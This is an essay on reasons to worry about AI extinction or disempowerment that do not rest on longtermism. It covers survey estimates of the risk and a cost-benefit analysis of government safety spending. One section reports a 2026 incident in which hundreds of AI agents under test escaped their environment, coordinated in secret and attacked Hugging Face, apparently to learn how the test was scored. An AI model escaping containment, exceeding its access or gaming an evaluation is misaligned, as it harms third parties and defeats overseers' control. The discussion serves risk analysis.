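# The case for concern about AI catastrophe without longtermism: people alive now, consent, duties to the past and civilizational virtue

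## What it means to leave longtermism out

Philosophers and AI researchers have warned for years that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. They roughly mean an event or process in which AI kills most or all people, or permanently takes control of their affairs. The warning raises the factual question of how likely this is, and the moral question of why preventing it should take priority over other good uses of the same money and effort.

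The best-known argument for concern about AI catastrophe, at least among philosophers, is about the far future. Humanity might last for millions of years, so a catastrophe now could prevent an enormous number of people from ever living, and that loss would far outweigh everything else at stake. This argument belongs to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Many people find it unpersuasive, and some find it alarming, but they still strongly want to keep AI from killing everyone. They can appeal instead to the danger to people alive now, the wrong of imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it, debts to earlier generations, and the virtues a civilization ought to have. Christian, Jewish and Muslim ethics offer further arguments.

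### The outcomes and the moral views

Extinction means that all humans die and leave no descendants. Disempowerment means a lasting loss of human control over the human future, whether or not people die. For example, machines might run the firms, ministries and armies while people live comfortably but can't change anything important by voting or striking. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how this could happen without a sudden revolt by machines. In the paper's account, AI becomes the more competitive choice in work, decision making, art and even companionship, and this gradually breaks down the feedback that kept institutions responsive to people.

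Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist on distinguishing these endpoints. They argue that handing decisions to machines isn't yet permanent disempowerment, as long as people keep a realistic way of taking the decisions back. They also argue that evidence that AI could cause severe disruption doesn't show that it could cause extinction. People live in many different places and circumstances, and some might adapt, so anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction has to explain why nobody would.

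In *Existential risk*, the second chapter of *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) treats an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The term covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment. It also covers a scenario Ord described to the interviewer Andy Fitch, in which a disaster ruins the environment so badly that the survivors can never rebuild civilization and remain foragers.

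Whether a catastrophe counts as existential doesn't depend on how bad it is for the people alive at the time. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley note that a disaster isn't existential if humanity recovers from it, even after many millennia. They use a separate term, global catastrophe, for any event that kills at least five billion people. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *The Precipice* (2020), Ord imagines an existential catastrophe that harms nobody alive, in which everyone vanishes painlessly at the end of a natural life and no one comes after. He thinks almost no realistic scenario looks like that. But someone who cares only about people alive now has an overwhelming reason to prevent the five billion deaths and hardly any reason to prevent the painless ending. Disempowerment that leaves people comfortable falls somewhere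 in between, and how bad it is for them depends on how much they mind losing control.

*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) defines longtermism, roughly, as the belief that making the far future go better is one of the most important moral tasks people face today. A longtermist might pay for a refuge that would help survivors of a future disaster rebuild, even though it would do little for anyone living today.

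A person-affecting view holds that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. On this view, a couple who decide not to have a child do not wrong that child, however happy the child would have been. Some versions count future people as well as existing ones. Others count only people who already exist, and this narrower version matters most here because it is the hardest test for any argument about extinction.

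Consequentialism is the view that an act is right or wrong only because of how good or bad its outcomes are. On this view, breaking a promise is wrong only if it turns out worse than keeping it. Aggregation means adding up different people's gains and losses and using the total to decide what to do. Someone who aggregates without limit would let one person die to spare enough other people a headache.

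### Whose interests count, and how

Spelled out, the standard longtermist argument runs like this:

1. If humanity survives, the number of people who will live in the future is probably enormous.
2. Their lives will probably be good on the whole.
3. It is better if the future contains more good lives.
4. So the loss of all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, and preventing it deserves very great effort.

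*Ethics of existential risk*, a wiki entry by Pablo, Leo and MichaelA for the effective altruism community, cites an estimate that the universe could sustain around 10<sup>35</sup> biological human beings, or around 10<sup>58</sup> digital minds.

Most of the difficulty lies in the third premise, which combines the idea that people who may never exist count with the idea that their lives should be added into a sum. A critic can reject either idea and keep the other. Discussions of AI risk often conflate them, as though anyone who doubts that possible people count must also doubt cost-benefit analysis, or the reverse.

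A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit shows what changes when longtermism is left out. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was much greater than the step from peace to 99%, because only the last step destroys the whole human future. A critic who leaves out possible people but still adds up lives would reverse that ranking. In a world of eight billion, the smaller war kills about 7.9 billion people, and the larger war kills 80 million more. A critic who refuses to add up lives at all might still judge the last step uniquely terrible, perhaps because it ends everything earlier generations built, and no estimate of the future population would change that judgement.

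Arguments for preventing catastrophe differ on whose interests count, and on whether those interests count by being added up or in some other way, such as through rights, duties and virtues. The table below sorts the main arguments on both points, with an extra column for parties who are neither alive now nor merely possible.

| | People alive now | People who may never exist | The dead, or humanity as a whole |
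|---|---|---|---|
| **Through totals** | Danger to people alive now; cost-benefit analysis; the gains from faster AI development | The standard longtermist argument | |
| **Without totals** | Consent to risk; religious duties to protect life | Duties to future generations | Duties to the past; civilizational virtue; the value of humanity's survival |

Cost-benefit analysis is the argument people most often misclassify. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should do much more to reduce catastrophic risk even if future generations don't matter at all. Their calculation adds up what lower risk is worth to everyone alive and compares the total with the cost. This should satisfy critics who think possible people have no claims, but not those who object to settling matters of life and death by sums. The conclusion also depends on what else is counted. If faster AI development would save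 enough living people from disease, the same method could favour speed over caution.

The argument from danger to people alive now is a little more flexible than its place in the table suggests. Its simplest version compares numbers of deaths, but a person can fear for the lives of family and neighbours without counting deaths. In the argument from consent, if a company exposes people to a risk of death they haven't accepted, each of them has a separate complaint, and a large benefit to somebody else doesn't obviously answer it.

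The argument from duties to the past avoids both commitments. It holds that the living owe a duty to the dead, who handed down a world on the understanding that their heirs would hand it on in turn. Future people benefit if the duty is met, but the duty doesn't grow with their number. A generation that failed in it would wrong its ancestors whether a thousand future lives were lost or a trillion.

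Two entries fit the table less neatly. The value of humanity's survival can be a claim about outcomes, so a consequentialist can accept it, but one can think it good that human beings exist without thinking it better for there to be more of them. Duties to future generations are hard to apply to extinction. If a generation poisons the rivers, people born later have a complaint against it, but if it causes extinction, there is nobody later to complain. Religious arguments mostly belong in the lower row, though believers owe some of these duties to God, who has no column in the table.

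An argument's inclusion in the table doesn't settle how strong a conclusion it can support. Pablo and colleagues distinguish between a moral view on which reducing existential risk is good and one on which it should take priority over other causes. This distinction matters a lot for people who don't appeal to the huge number of possible future lives. Someone moved only by a duty to ancestors may agree that preventing extinction is worthwhile and still give priority to fighting malaria.

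### Ord's five grounds, and a quarrel over a word

*The Precipice* is the usual starting point for arguments of this kind because Ord sets out five grounds for concern about existential catastrophe in its second chapter. The plainest concerns the present, since a catastrophe would be terrible for everyone alive when it struck. The one that moves Ord most concerns the future, since humanity would lose everything it could still become. A third concerns the past, since we would fail to pass on what earlier generations built. Ord also appeals to civilizational virtue, meaning traits such as prudence and patience ascribed to humanity as a whole. Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, notes that writers on existential risk have appealed to virtue much less than to consequences or duties.

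The last ground is cosmic significance. Earth may be the only place in the universe with intelligent life, perhaps with any life. If so, human extinction would remove something that exists nowhere else. This argument from rarity depends on a sweeping claim about the universe that nobody can yet check, but not on a large future population. It belongs with the arguments about the value of humanity's survival.

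Ord doesn't ask his readers to accept all five. He told the Future of Life Institute that any one is enough if it gives a person reason to care about not letting the future be destroyed. In the numerical version of the argument from the future, even a tiny chance of extinction matters because 10<sup>30</sup> people might otherwise live. Ord said he had always found this version a bit like a trick, similar to a proof that zero equals one, where you can't find the faulty step but still don't believe the result. He added that people from the humanities find it alarming that anyone would make moral decisions that way.

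Ord is inclined to count a person who accepts only the argument from the past as a longtermist. He favours a broad definition that would include someone deeply moved by Edmund Burke's idea of society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn, who doesn't want to belong to the generation that breaks it. The wording in *Essays on Longtermism* supports his view, since it doesn't refer to numbers. But philosophers tend to use the term more narrowly. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, observe that the recent defences of longtermism they list all appeal, in one way or another, to the astronomical scale of the far future.

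The choice of definition isn't deep, but it matters in practice. The broad definition counts nearly anyone with a strong reason to want humanity to continue as a longtermist, which leaves no convenient word for the premise people actually dispute, the one about the number of future lives. Here, "without longtermism" therefore means without that premise. An argument may still mention future people, or even depend on there being some, as long as it doesn't depend on how many there are.

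### Why people want such arguments

Many people reject the premise, either because they don't think a possible person loses anything by never existing or because they find its implications unacceptable. Jim Holt, who reviewed Ord's book for The New York Review of Books, illustrates the difficulty with a simple model. Suppose each century of civilization has the same value V and the risk of doom stays at one in six per century. Humanity can then expect to last about six centuries, so its future is worth 6V. Halving the risk to one in twelve raises that to 12V, and halving it again raises it to 24V. The second halving adds twice as much value as the first, so the safer humanity gets, the more each further halving is worth and the more the present generation has to give up for it. Holt fears that people who reason like this will become "moral slaves" to the future. He also thinks Ord says too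 little about why the disappearance of humanity should matter to the living.

Ord answers the charge of slavery by comparing time with place. Believing that people matter equally wherever they are born doesn't commit anyone to unlimited sacrifice for foreigners, and he sees no reason why equality across time should be different, since a moral theory can limit the sacrifices it requires. That seems right, but the limits then come from something other than the premise about numbers, and a reader who already holds those other moral ideas may wonder how much the premise adds.

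Many religious ethicists distrust moral arguments that add up outcomes, because if God forbids an act, no total of good results can make it permissible. In his letter to the Romans, Paul rejects doing evil so that good may come, and a figure like 10<sup>35</sup> lives could seem to excuse almost any evil. These ethicists object more to adding up outcomes than to caring about descendants, who matter a great deal in all three traditions.

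Governments answer to living voters. Ord told Fitch that most of the people affected by what governments do today can't vote, because they are children or haven't been born. He suggested ombudspersons to speak for them, possibly with seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords. Shulman and Thornley start from what current voters want. They argue that a democratic government can't use the longtermist argument to guide its policy, because most voters care somewhat about whether future generations exist, but not enough to accept extreme sacrifices for a minuscule cut in existential risk. The government can still appeal to voters' interest in staying alive.

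## The argument from danger to people alive now

Nearly every voter wants to stay alive, and wants the same for family and friends. On the moral side, the argument from present danger needs little more than that:

1. There is a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the lifetimes of people now living.
2. Such a catastrophe would kill those people or take away their control over their lives.
3. People can cut the chance at a bearable cost.
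4. Everyone has strong reason to prevent harm of this kind.
5. So governments, companies and citizens would be right to take strong action.

Only the fourth premise is a moral one, and a utilitarian, a Kantian and someone who has never studied philosophy can all accept it. The argument doesn't require a view on whether people who may never exist have claims. But it depends heavily on its factual premises. If the estimated chance of catastrophe turned out to be a million times too high, a longtermist who counts 10<sup>35</sup> future lives could still reach much the same conclusion, but someone who counts only people alive now could not.

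### Early statements

Two blog posts from 2022 made the argument plainly to effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Effective altruists often introduced newcomers to AI risk through arguments about the far future.

Nanda (2022), in *Post 45: Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*, called discussion of longtermism an unnecessary distraction. Nanda works on AI safety but doesn't really think of himself as a longtermist. He thought it enough to show that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and his own estimate was probably 10–20%. He argued that engineers may build systems that are more capable than people, make plans, and understand how power works. More power would help such a system reach almost any goal, so it might well compete with humanity for power. Nanda compared humans in that situation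 to gorillas, which survive because people want them to.

Two months later, Alexander (2022) made the point more bluntly in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. He cited a forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If that was right, AI with the wrong goals might kill any reader under about fifty, along with everyone they knew, and he saw no need to begin the argument with people living in the year 30,000.

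Alexander also thought that longtermists and thoughtful short-termists rarely disagree in practice, and he had to contrive a case in which they do. In it, someone can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people then alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is as good as preventing 100 million deaths. A person who counts only the living has no reason to prefer either, while a longtermist clearly prefers to remove the risk of war.

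The best-known public warning doesn't appeal to the far future either. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that places the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), state their version in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarises their reasoning, which is that AI progress won't stop at the human level, that the goals engineers specify in training will stop constraining a system once it can rewrite itself, and that engineers can't inspect the plans of networks they grow instead of designing. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore go far beyond Nanda's 1% and think catastrophe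 would almost certainly follow if anyone built superhuman AI with present methods, though this doesn't predict that anyone will build it.

### What AI researchers estimate

Much of the survey evidence on the first premise comes from AI Impacts, which has polled AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected answers for the latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

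The main survey question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives this wording and the 2023 results, in which 1,321 researchers gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In the latest round, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers.

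The lower end of the range matters more for the argument. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of respondents' estimates as 1%, 10% and 25%, so about three quarters of them put the chance at or above Nanda's threshold of 1%.

That result is easy to overstate. Aaron Scher of MIRI, speaking on TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), described the median view as roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". But the researchers were answering a question about extinction *or* disempowerment, and the 10% does not separate the two. The question also has no deadline, whereas the first premise is about the lifetimes of people now living. Another of the researchers' answers partly fills that gap. They gave even odds that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, when someone aged thirty in 2026 will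 be forty-six.

Even that date depends on the question's wording. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every *occupation*, the date for even odds moved 56 years later, to 2098. If wording can change an answer that much, one shouldn't put much weight on the difference between 5% and 10%. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its respondents.

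Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objected to how an earlier round of the survey framed the question, and reported the worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replied that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the method, perhaps partly because the write-up of the 2022 round was so terse. When another study asked more than 4,000 researchers an open-ended question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. But a researcher who worries more about disinformation could still put the chance of extinction at about 5%.

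Other polls use different outcomes and deadlines:

- Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity overall.
- The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. As Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg answered 60–80%. Others thought the risk low and the evidence very weak, and some thought nobody knows enough to give a number.
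- In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks to have a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. Here, though, "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars. A million deaths is one eight-thousandth of humanity.

Individual estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), and notes that people mean different things by "doom". It gives 10–20% for the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives 50% for him. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade didn't seem unreasonable, and added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

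Some of the people who know the newest AI systems best give high estimates of the risk. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, but only without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, a pioneer of the field, on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". These people have seen more than outsiders, but many chose their work because they were already worried.

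The Forecasting Research Institute tries to do better by asking AI experts and experienced forecasters precise questions and scoring their accuracy over time. In spring 2026 it asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. A Bloomberg article published in Greek by Insider.gr calls the institute's polls the best attempt it has found. The article's own answer to whether AI will kill everyone is "probably not", but it describes the odds as still worryingly high. In an earlier forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with outstanding prediction records) put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, well below the experts' figure. A good record of predicting elections and wars two years ahead may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away, but the AI experts have no such record.

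Given this evidence, 1% looks like an ordinary opinion among informed people, and it is hard to be confident that the true figure is far lower, though the evidence does not establish an exact number.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. The agents broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers running the test didn't know. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. In METR's judgement, the main purpose seems to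 have been to work out how the test was scored.

The attack ran from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

AI systems have now escaped from a test, and hundreds of agents have coordinated with one another. Before that summer, a sceptic could reasonably treat both as speculation. A leading developer lost control of its systems for days without noticing, in a setting it had designed to contain them, which is fairly direct evidence that present methods of control are unreliable.

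The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. Nobody died, and nothing METR reported suggests that the agents were trying to hurt people. OpenAI had assigned them to hack, so the failure was partly due to the test's design. To kill everyone, AI systems would need two abilities that the incident did not test. They would have to keep operating while people who knew about them tried hard to shut them down, and they would need some way to reach every inhabited place on Earth.

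As a rough illustration, suppose a person gave AI catastrophe a 5% chance before July and thinks such an incident is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. By Bayes' rule, her odds should double from 1 to 19 to 2 to 19, which raises the probability to about 9.5%. If she thinks sloppy testing would make such incidents about equally likely in either world, her estimate should hardly change. People who disagreed about the risk in June may therefore still disagree about it, even if they agree on every detail of the attack.

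### Reasons for doubt

A lot of the doubt about the first premise is about timing. Herd (2024) observes in *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist* that people often begin by saying that AI wouldn't kill humans, when they mainly mean that they don't expect human-level AI in their lifetimes. That belief has become harder to hold. When AI Impacts asked researchers the same question, the year by which they expected even odds of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest.

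From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* draws on economic history instead. Industrial and scientific revolutions brought a burst of innovation and then diminishing returns, because exponential growth eventually needs exponential resources. This is a decent reason to expect AI progress to plateau at some point, but a much weaker reason to expect the plateau before AI becomes dangerous, and in October 2026 AI systems were still producing new mathematics. To conclude from this history that the chance of catastrophe is below 1%, one would have to be about 99% sure that progress will stop in time or that the resulting AI will be safe.

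Sceptics also point out that catastrophe requires a chain of events. Engineers must build superhuman AI, it must pursue goals of its own, those goals must conflict with ours, it must escape control, and it must then defeat any resistance. The probabilities multiply, so if each of the five steps has a 50% chance given the ones before, the whole chain has a chance of about 3%. But the steps have to average less than about 40% for the total to fall below 1%, and with 90% at each step the total is 59%. The chain argument is therefore effective against claims that catastrophe is nearly certain, but much less effective against Nanda's argument.

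Humanity's survival so far is good evidence that the risk of extinction from asteroids and volcanoes is low, because people have faced both throughout history. But people have never lived alongside machines smarter than themselves, so that survival record can't show how dangerous such machines would be.

Hanania asks what a non-expert should do when the field can't agree on anything. Disagreement is a reason to distrust any single estimate, but not to act as if the risk were zero. One reader replied to him that chances of 2% and 17% call for very similar policies, since we would want to cut either one at least a hundredfold. Another pointed out that some optimistic forecasters may be assuming that governments will step in. If so, it would be circular to cite their low estimates as a reason for governments not to.

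LeCun thinks the fear of an AI takeover is overblown. TVW quotes him as calling "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because AI will mediate the information people receive. This is a serious worry, and it resembles disempowerment by AI, except that a few companies or governments would gain control. Someone who agrees with LeCun may reject most of the case that AI could cause extinction and still accept a version of the argument from danger to people alive now.

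### Why one in a hundred is different from one in a trillion

Taking 1% as the chance that everyone dies, and 8 billion as the world's population, the expected number of deaths is

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000,

roughly the toll of the Second World War. "Expected" is a term from probability theory, and no one expects exactly this to happen. With a chance of 99% nobody dies of this cause, and with a chance of 1% everybody does. The 80 million is an average over both outcomes, which makes it possible to compare a gamble with a certain loss. In the same sense, cutting the chance from 1% to 0.9% saves 8 million lives. Even the superforecasters' 0.4% comes to 32 million deaths.

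Many people distrust calculations like this, because large enough stakes can make any fantasy look worth acting on. In a puzzle that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks a passer-by for his wallet and threatens otherwise to kill 10<sup>30</sup> people by magic. The passer-by thinks there is one chance in 10<sup>20</sup> that the threat is real. The expected number of deaths if he refuses is then 10 billion, so apparently he should hand over the wallet. If he becomes more doubtful, the stranger can name a bigger number.

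The present-generation case differs because its stakes are capped at the number of people alive. At one chance in 10<sup>20</sup>, the expected toll among 8 billion people is less than a ten-billionth of one death, which is too small to justify attention however extreme the story about AI. The size of the probability also matters, because people can use evidence to judge, even if badly, whether a risk is nearer 1% or 10%, but nobody could tell one chance in 10<sup>20</sup> from one in 10<sup>25</sup>.

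Ordinary caution is also enough reason to take a 1% risk seriously, without any theory of expected value. Nanda points out that people want bridges and planes to have failure rates far below 0.1%, whatever they think about decision theory. Risks of this size also add up. A civilization that ran a 1% risk of destruction every year would have about a 40% chance of being destroyed within fifty years.

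The argument depends on the 1% figure being roughly right. A commenter on *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* suggested that the true figure may be one in a billion. The expected number of deaths would then be eight, and the argument would fail, as it seems it should if people alive now are in so little danger.

Even if the chance of catastrophe isn't tiny, one donor or researcher might lower it by only one part in a billion, or not at all. Alexander doubted that anyone can reliably calculate effects even as small as one in a million. The same is true of one vote, or of one inspector's extra hour on a safe aircraft, but that doesn't make elections or inspections pointless. A government or a group of companies can plausibly change the risk by a noticeable amount, so the argument applies most directly to them. It is weaker as advice to one person choosing between AI safety and a charity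 that distributes bed nets.

### What the living lose if nobody dies

Nobody needs persuading that death is bad for them. Disempowerment takes more explaining, since the people concerned might be healthy, well fed and entertained.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues worry about losing the feedback that keeps institutions responsive. Much of that feedback exists because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If machines do the work and the fighting, people will keep their comforts only as long as whoever or whatever runs the system continues to provide them. In a comment under his post, Herd imagines people starving because they can't compete with AI for any job. He doesn't think this is the most likely catastrophe, but it shows how a bloodless loss of control could later turn deadly. People alive now would therefore lose their security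 first, and someone could object to that without caring about self-government.

People who lose all power also lose the ability to correct mistakes, because they can no longer get rid of a bad policy by voting or striking.

Suppose, though, that the machines do treat people well and continue to do so. Whether anyone is then worse off depends on what makes a life go well. If only pleasant experience counts, a contented person loses nothing. If it matters that people get what they want, everyone who wants a say in their country's future loses something, whether or not they notice. Others think self-direction is good in itself, and would compare disempowered humanity to a capable adult under a guardian's care. Most people would resent such a guardian, even if the guardian were kind and generous.

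Ordinary people have very little control over the world now, so disempowerment may take little individual influence from each of them. A Portuguese bus driver doesn't steer the global economy, and her vote almost never decides an election. But she belongs to a union, a town and a nation through which people can change things together, and she benefits from that even if she never goes to a meeting. Disempowerment would take this shared power away from everyone at once.

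The harm of losing control is still hard to count in deaths, which matters when interpreting the surveys. Multiplying the researchers' median of 10% by 8 billion people gives 800 million expected deaths only if every catastrophe they had in mind kills everyone. If half of the 10% is painless disempowerment, and losing control is a tenth as bad as dying, the extinction half contributes 400 million expected deaths and the other half the equivalent of 40 million. Someone who thinks comfortable disempowerment is harmless would leave out the 40 million. Either way, at least half of the original total remains, so the argument depends little on the value of control unless one thinks that nearly all the risk is of painless disempowerment.

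### From danger to action

The conclusion also depends on the third premise, that people can do something about the danger without giving up too much. In the AI Impacts survey, 72% of researchers wanted more safety research, but they were divided over which global pace of development would make them most optimistic: 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. Someone can be very afraid of AI and still doubt that a given measure would help, for instance because a country that paused alone might lose its lead to a less careful developer.

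How strong the action should be depends on how high the risk is and what burdens the action imposes. A 1% chance of catastrophe seems plenty to justify having outsiders test a powerful model before its release. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a much bigger step, a halt that all the relevant companies and governments would have to coordinate. Anyone who supports the halt for the sake of people alive now needs either a higher estimate of the risk or some confidence that the halt would work, and also has to weigh any benefits those people would miss.

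The argument also doesn't show that AI should come first. Nanda accepts that someone could agree with everything he says about the danger and still reasonably think global poverty or factory farming is a bigger problem. That comparison depends largely on the cost of each life saved.

### Catastrophes after everyone now alive has died

The argument gives no reason to prevent a catastrophe that happens after everyone now alive has died. A child born in 2026 would be 74 in 2100 and 124 in 2150, so if AI killed everyone in 2150, it would kill almost nobody who is alive today. That disaster would hardly count if only the interests of people alive now mattered. Forecasts "by 2100" therefore need some care, since a catastrophe in 2035 would kill far more of today's people than one in 2095.

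More strangely, the argument implies that delaying a catastrophe can be as good as preventing it. A treaty that pushed a catastrophe back from 2040 to 2160 would be enough, even if the later catastrophe were then certain. Similarly, disempowerment that lasts a hundred years is no worse for people alive now than disempowerment that lasts forever. Most people will feel that this leaves something out, and they may well care about grandchildren who aren't born yet, but that concern needs a different argument to support it.

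William MacAskill, a leading advocate of longtermism, raised a practical form of this problem in a reply to Alexander's post. He thought any agreement between longtermists and people moved by present danger was fragile. If AI progress slowed and the danger receded, people who had joined out of fear for their own lives might leave to do something else, and the present-generation case would justify their leaving.

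## How much spending the safety of people alive now would justify

Someone can accept that AI endangers people alive now without knowing whether a government should spend a million dollars on the problem or a trillion. Governments face the same question with roads, aircraft and air pollution, where they could always buy a little more safety. Economists have given governments a standard way to decide when to stop spending, and when applied to catastrophes, it justifies surprisingly large sums.

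### The value of a statistical life

Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to lower their own risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million, and on average this would prevent one death. Economists call that $7 million the value of a statistical life. It describes what people will pay for small cuts in risk when nobody knows who will benefit. It isn't the price of any particular person's life, and hardly anyone would accept it in exchange for certain death.

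Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from surveys or from people's behavior, such as whether they buy bicycle helmets and smoke alarms, or how much more employers have to pay them for dangerous work. US agencies rely mainly on wage data. Shulman and Thornley take their values from the US Department of Transportation, whose main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

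Agencies also discount later benefits, because money could earn a return in the meantime and because people prefer to have benefits sooner. At 7% a year, a benefit of $1.97 in ten years is worth $1 today. Philosophers often argue about discounting the lives of people in the remote future. Discounting makes less difference over ten years, but it still weakens the case for prevention.

### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

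Shulman and Thornley ask whether the US government should fund a ten-year programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They take their risk estimates largely from Ord, who put the chance over the next century at 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people or more. If the risk is the same in every decade, the chance in the next decade is about 1.85%. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying this way within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

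They expect the programme to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population below 9 billion, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5 in 9, so each American's own risk falls by about 0.055 points. For 330 million people, that gives

0.00055 × 330,000,000 = 181,500 lives saved on average.

At $7 million each, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays everything at the start and the benefit arrives only at the end, so they discount the whole amount by 7% a year for ten years:

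$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07<sup>10</sup> = $646 billion.

The years of life the programme would save are worth $646 billion, which is more than its $400 billion cost. About 80% of those years, worth about $517 billion, would belong to Americans who were already alive in 2025. So the programme's benefits would exceed its cost even if we gave no weight to foreigners or to people who aren't born yet.

These inputs are deliberately hard on the conclusion. With the ones Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, the benefit is over 20 times the cost. Changing one input at a time shows where the increase comes from:

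| Inputs | Benefit | Benefit ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1-point cut, $7 million a life, 7% discount rate | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| The same, but with a 0.5-point cut | $3.2 trillion | 8 |
| Also with $11.8 million a life | $5.5 trillion | 14 |
| Also with a 3% discount rate | $8.05 trillion | 20 |

Most of the increase comes from assuming that the programme works five times as well, which is the assumption with the least support. Even the 0.1-point cut is Shulman and Thornley's judgement, which they don't derive. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and they think it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. A 0.5-point cut would remove more than a quarter of the 1.85% risk, which seems like a lot to expect from one country's spending.

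### Where the sum fails

On the hard inputs, the benefit covers the $400 billion cost only if the programme cuts the risk by at least about 0.062 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600. The margin is thin, since an effect 40% smaller than Shulman and Thornley assume would not justify the spending. If only Americans already alive count, the cut has to be at least 0.077 points. If a life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, 0.025 points is enough. A cut of only 0.01 points would be too small on either set of inputs, with a benefit of $65 billion on the first and $161 billion on the second.

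Health economists often price a year of healthy life instead of a whole life, and this method gives a similarly close result. At $100,000 a year, the 0.1-point cut is worth $412 billion, which only just passes. At $50,000, a threshold that American researchers often cite, it is worth half as much and fails.

AI is also a small part of the programme. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley list, about $300 billion is for pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The pandemic measures hardly need a forecast of extinction to justify them. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures' annual cost. There is no comparable record of past AI disasters to support the AI spending.

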